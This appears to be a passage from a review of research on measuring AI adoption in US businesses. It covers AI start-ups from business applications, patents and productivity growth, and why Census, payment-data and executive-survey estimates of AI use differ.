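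About 22,000 applications remained, or one in 2,700. By 2019 they had produced about 1,300 start-ups with employees. Professional, scientific and technical services accounted for 56% of the applications. Fewer than 10% were in the information sector, although it had the highest rates of AI use in the Bureau's surveys.

The annual number of AI applications was stable until 2011, began to rise in 2012, rose further from 2016 and jumped in 2023. A chart in the review by Dinlersoz and colleagues links the three increases to advances in image processing, deep learning and generative AI. The timing makes this plausible. However, business formation in technical services and information also surged after the pandemic, which may account for part of the later increase.

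AI applicants expected to employ more people than other applicants expected to. *Starting Up AI* also reports that they were more likely to become employers. The 2025 review reports only that AI applications more often had the features of those that usually lead to hiring, and leaves open whether they led to hiring more often.

The businesses that did hire had more employees, higher revenue and higher average pay than other start-ups of the same age and industry. They were also more likely to close. Their revenue per worker was about the same, but because their pay was higher, a larger share of their revenue went to wages. For example, if revenue is $200,000 per worker, a start-up that pays $80,000 on average spends 40% of its revenue on wages, while one that pays $60,000 spends 30%.

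The 2019 survey had found the opposite for advanced technologies in general, whose users spent a smaller share of revenue on wages. This may be because a young company building an AI product needs expensive engineers before it has many customers, while an established manufacturer may buy a robot to save on labor.

Dinlersoz and his co-authors call the pattern "up-or-out", meaning that AI start-ups tend either to grow or to fail. The higher failure rate probably makes the averages for older AI start-ups look better, because those averages cover only the survivors.

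The method also relies on what applicants choose to write. They may mention AI to make an ordinary business sound sophisticated, or use it heavily and see no reason to say so on a tax form. Comparing the three answers excludes the sushi restaurant, but not a marketing agency that calls itself AI-driven and rarely uses the technology. The keywords also can't reliably separate firms that make AI from firms that use it.

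This matters most for the jump in 2023, when news coverage of AI gave applicants more reason to mention it. The applications record how many founders wanted to present their business as an AI company more reliably than how many were running one. The later success or failure of start-ups can help distinguish these groups, but the 2023 applicants were too new for that. CES has since begun extending the approach to robotics and other technologies, using machine learning to classify the applications.

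### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The most recent of these studies returns to patents. American spending on research has risen for decades while productivity growth has stayed fairly flat. Many economists conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, so that the same growth takes more and more researchers. Computer chips are a standard example. By the late 2010s, doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

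Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that this argument treats two steps as one. Research has to produce ideas, and those ideas have to produce growth. A weakness in either step, or a slowdown unrelated to research, would make each researcher appear to contribute less. To examine the steps separately, they used patents as a measure of ideas and assembled a 45-year record of patenting by all US firms.

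They found no sign that the first step, turning research into patents, has become less productive. The average number of patents for a given amount of research has gone up. The estimated increase in a firm's patenting when its research rises by 1% has stayed flat or grown. After accounting for research effort, they found no systematic long-run decline in patenting.

For the second step, they compared the growth of each firm's patents with the growth of its output per worker. A simplified version of the comparison is

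$$g = a_t + b\,p$$

where $g$ is the firm's productivity growth in a given year, $p$ is the growth of its patents, $b$ is the strength of the link between them, and $a_t$ is the average growth that patents don't account for. They found that $b$ was positive and fairly steady, while $a_t$ declined.

Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 0.1 and a firm's patents grow by 10% a year, which adds one percentage point to its growth. If $a_t$ is 2%, the firm grows by 3%. If $a_t$ later falls to 1%, it grows by only 2%, even though its patents add as much as before. Someone who looked only at research spending and total growth would see the same research yielding less and might wrongly blame a shortage of ideas.

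The conclusion depends on how well patents measure ideas. The number of patents can rise because protection has become more valuable, even if the number of inventions stays the same, as in Zolas's early model. Firms might also be dividing the same invention among more patents. Fort and colleagues partly addressed this concern in the first version of the paper, from 2025, where they counted researchers instead of research spending and found little evidence of a long-run decline even in high-quality patents.

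A firm that is doing well for other reasons can afford more research and more patent lawyers, so the steady link between patents and growth does not prove that patents cause growth. The study therefore challenges the claim that research has become less productive more strongly than it shows that research drives growth as much as it ever did.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a commentary by the economic policy think tank EIG, applies the paper's finding to AI. Large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could help restore growth if a shortage of ideas were holding it back, but adding researchers, human or artificial, may do much less if the obstacle lies elsewhere.

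## Why do estimates of AI adoption differ so much?

McElheran and colleagues estimated that 5.8% of American firms used AI in 2017. In September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the Census Bureau put the figure at 3.7%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI use fell, because the two estimates come from different surveys, which asked different questions about different lengths of time and treated uncertain answers differently. Estimates from outside the Bureau vary even more, with some above 70%.

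### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

The 3.7% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Bureau runs every two weeks. The CES technology team had recently finished analyzing the 2019 ABS module when AI chatbots took off, but ABS results often describe a period two years in the past. As Dinlersoz and colleagues explain, the team therefore worked with the division that runs the BTOS to add two questions from September 2023: whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks, and whether it expected to in the next six months. Both questions linked to the definition of AI that the Bureau had tested for the ABS. The team also drew on the ABS modules for a longer supplement, which ran that winter and again two years later.

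Bonney, Breaux and colleagues published the first detailed results in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024). Six of the nine authors had worked on the ABS studies. Zolas, who left the Bureau in 2024, is not an author of this paper or its 2026 successor, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Each year the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels. A different panel of about 200,000 receives the survey every two weeks, so each business receives it every twelve weeks. Replying is voluntary, and about 16% did so in the first winter and around 10% during the second supplement, compared with 69% for the mandatory ABS. Even 10% came to about 117,000 businesses, so chance has little effect on the national figures. A greater worry is that businesses that reply may differ from those that don't.

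The U.S. Census Bureau weights the answers to correct for uneven response by state, sector and size, but its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) puts every business with 20 or more employees in one size group, so the weights can't correct for a poor response from the largest companies. Interest in AI probably has little effect on who replies, because most questions are about business conditions such as demand, hiring and prices.

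### Definitions, periods and "don't know"

The 2018 ABS listed five AI-related technologies without calling them AI. Some firms may therefore have reported driverless carts or voice recognition that contained no AI. The BTOS question uses the term "AI" and gives a few examples. A doctor who dictates notes would probably tick "voice recognition" on a list, but might say no when asked whether their medical practice uses artificial intelligence.

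Estimates can depend heavily on the definition of AI use. In a 2021 Census survey of manufacturing plants, Dinlersoz and colleagues found that 23% of plants used AI in some form, but only 13% did under a stricter definition similar to the one in the ABS.

The 2019 ABS module did ask about "artificial intelligence", so its 3.2% is a better baseline for the BTOS than the 5.8%. But the module asked firms about three years, while the BTOS asks about two weeks. A shop that used AI only to forecast its Christmas sales would count as a user in the ABS, but would count in the BTOS only if the survey covered the two weeks when it made the forecast. The shorter period should lower the BTOS figure, so the true increase since 2016–2018 may be larger than the difference between the two figures.

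The ABS studies that produced the 5.8% and the 3.2% also left out firms that answered "don't know". The BTOS keeps them in the total, partly because a firm that plans to use AI may not be sure whether it has started. Suppose that of 1,000 firms, 54 say yes, 846 say no and 100 don't know. The adoption rate is then either

$$\frac{54}{1{,}000} = 5.4\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{54}{54 + 846} = 6.0\%$$

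Bonney and colleagues give both of these rates for February 2024. Of the two, the 6.0% is comparable with the earlier 3.2%, and comparing them implies that AI use had nearly doubled.

The choice matters more when the rate is a share of workers rather than firms. In the 2024 paper, firms that used AI had 34 employees on average, firms that didn't use it had 19, and firms that didn't know had 49. If the 1,000 firms have these average sizes, the 54 users employ 8.0% of all workers, or 10.3% once the uncertain firms are left out. Large companies may be less certain because the person who answers the survey often works in finance or accounting and may not know what other departments use.

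### From 3.7% to 25%

The table shows the share of all responding firms, including those that answered "don't know", that reported using AI. The figures from September 2026 onward come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
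| February 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | 5.4% |
| May 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 9.5% |
| November 2025 – January 2026 | AI in any business function | about 18% |
| April 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| September 21 – October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| October 5–18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
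| October 19 – November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed the wording of its survey question about AI use from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions", and the rate went from about 10% to about 17%. The original wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A government shutdown had halted the survey for more than six weeks, so a little of the increase may be real growth. But nearly all of it came from the new wording, because the rate had been rising by only about a quarter of a percentage point a month, which would account for less than half a point.

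The question's wording stayed the same as the rate rose from about 17% to 24.6% over the following eleven months, so this increase is much better evidence of growth. At first, the increase roughly matched firms' expectations. In the second supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and in Kent Applied's compilation the rate was between 20.6% and 21.8% from mid-May to late July 2026.

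The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026. Firms now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau attributed the change to Executive Order 14434, issued in September, in a notice quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The examples also changed, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to mostly business uses, such as marketing, coding and customer service. The unfamiliar name might lead some firms to answer no, and the more practical examples might lead others to answer yes.

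So far the results show no clear break. The first rate under the new wording was 0.4 points lower than the one before it, but the series had sometimes dropped by more than that between surveys. A better comparison is with the same panel's answers twelve weeks earlier. The first two surveys with the new wording show increases of 2.4 and 2.6 points over that period, within the range of 2.1 to 3.2 points from the three surveys before the change.

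### Did the Census Bureau undercount?

The best-known critic of the BTOS figures is Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which makes software for managing business spending. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (January 2026), he wrote that official estimates had stayed between 3% and 9% for two and a half years while the technology improved rapidly. Ramp's payment records showed 46.6% of businesses using AI.

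The official rate more than doubled between September 2023 and May 2025. Ramp counts how many of its own customers paid for an AI product in a given month. In *How we built The Ramp AI Index*, Kharazian accepts that these customers may be more likely than other businesses to adopt AI. He also points out that payment records miss free tools and employees' personal accounts, so the true rate among Ramp's customers could be higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) used Ramp's data to report that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026, but those data do not represent businesses in general.

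But Kharazian was right that the old question missed a lot of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) looked at a European survey in which firms report both whether they use AI and what for. Among firms that used AI, 21% used it in production and 35% in marketing and sales. On average across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it in production. About 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in early 2025. The economists applied this ratio and estimated that 34% were using it for some purpose. They concluded that the gap between high use by workers and low use by firms was "mostly illusory".

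That conclusion is too strong. When the Bureau widened its question, the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17%. By the economists' own method, the 10% rate implied that about 45% of firms were using AI for any purpose, so wording accounted for about a fifth of the predicted gap.

One reason may be that American firms had interpreted the old question broadly. In the first BTOS supplement, the most common application that firms reported using "in producing goods or services" was marketing automation. If many firms already counted marketing, widening the question would have added fewer new users than the European ratio suggested. The St. Louis Fed also notes that the European survey lists eight AI technologies. A list can remind firms of uses that a single general question does not.

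### Counting firms, workers and executives

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on who answers and what they are counting. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the BTOS with one survey of individuals and another of senior business leaders. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a worldwide survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and the latest figure from Ramp.

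| Source | Date | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | November 2025 – January 2026 | US firms using AI | 18% |
| BTOS | November 2025 – January 2026 | US workers at firms using AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Individuals using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | US labor force at firms using AI | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Firms using AI in four countries | 69% |
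| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organizations regularly use AI | nearly 90% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Ramp customers paying for AI | 55.9% |

McKinsey's figure is the easiest to explain. Its 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas the median US firm has fewer than five employees.

The difference between the 32% and the 78% is harder to explain, because both are shares of American workers in late 2025. Allen thinks the largest source of variation among the three surveys he compares is probably whom they sample and what unit they count. BTOS co-author John Haltiwanger gives evidence for this in a Richmond Fed interview, *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). His team found that adoption in the BTOS was higher, between 50% and 70%, among larger firms in sectors that use AI heavily, such as information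 and finance. He says the surveys of executives have a similar mix of firms, and that one, with a rate close to 80%, had only about 1,000 American respondents.

This explains much of the gap but probably not all of it. A senior executive may know about uses of AI that a clerk answering the BTOS does not. Executives may also count trivial uses, or want their firms to look modern. "Don't know" answers contribute too. In the invented example of 1,000 firms, those that answered "don't know" employed 21% of workers. If the same were true in late 2025, leaving them out would raise the 32% to about 41%.

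The figure for individuals gives some support to the claim that AI use is undercounted. If firms reported all the AI use by their employees, the share of workers using AI could not be higher than the share employed at firms that report using it. Yet 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, while only 32% of workers were at firms that reported using any AI. The two groups are not quite the same, since the BTOS excludes government employers, for example. But some firms probably don't know what their employees do with AI, or don't consider it use by the business.

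### Early findings in the newer data

Large firms are still the most likely to use AI. Averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 33.5% of those with 100–249 and 21.1% of those with five to nine. But adoption rose steadily with firm size in the ABS, and it no longer does. The rate among firms with one to four employees was 23.3%, higher than among those with five to nineteen. The first BTOS results showed the same pattern. Dinlersoz and colleagues suggest that newer AI suits small firms better because it does not require large amounts of a firm's own data.

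In the ABS, young firms led older ones in AI use only after accounting for firm size. Their lead was clearer in the BTOS in early 2024, when the unadjusted rate was 7.1% for the youngest group and 2.8% for the oldest.

The information sector has had high adoption rates throughout, reaching 39.7% in the spring of 2026. Manufacturing tied with information at about 12% in the 2018 ABS, but Bonney and colleagues place it among the lagging sectors in 2026. The ABS list of technologies may have favored manufacturing because it included machine vision and automated guided vehicles. Health care also ranked high in the ABS, but not in the first BTOS results. In the survey period ending November 1, 2026, its rate was 25.3%, almost the same as the national figure.

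In the first BTOS supplement, 81% of firms with no plans to adopt AI said it was not applicable to their business.

Reports of job losses also remain rare. In *AI and Employment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) compares the two supplements, in which firms reported how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the first, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. In the second, the shares were 2.3% and 2.0%. The shares in the 2019 ABS were much higher, at 15% and nearly 10%, but those answers covered three years, which gave firms far more time to notice an effect. Yotzov and colleagues also asked about a three-year period, and nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years.
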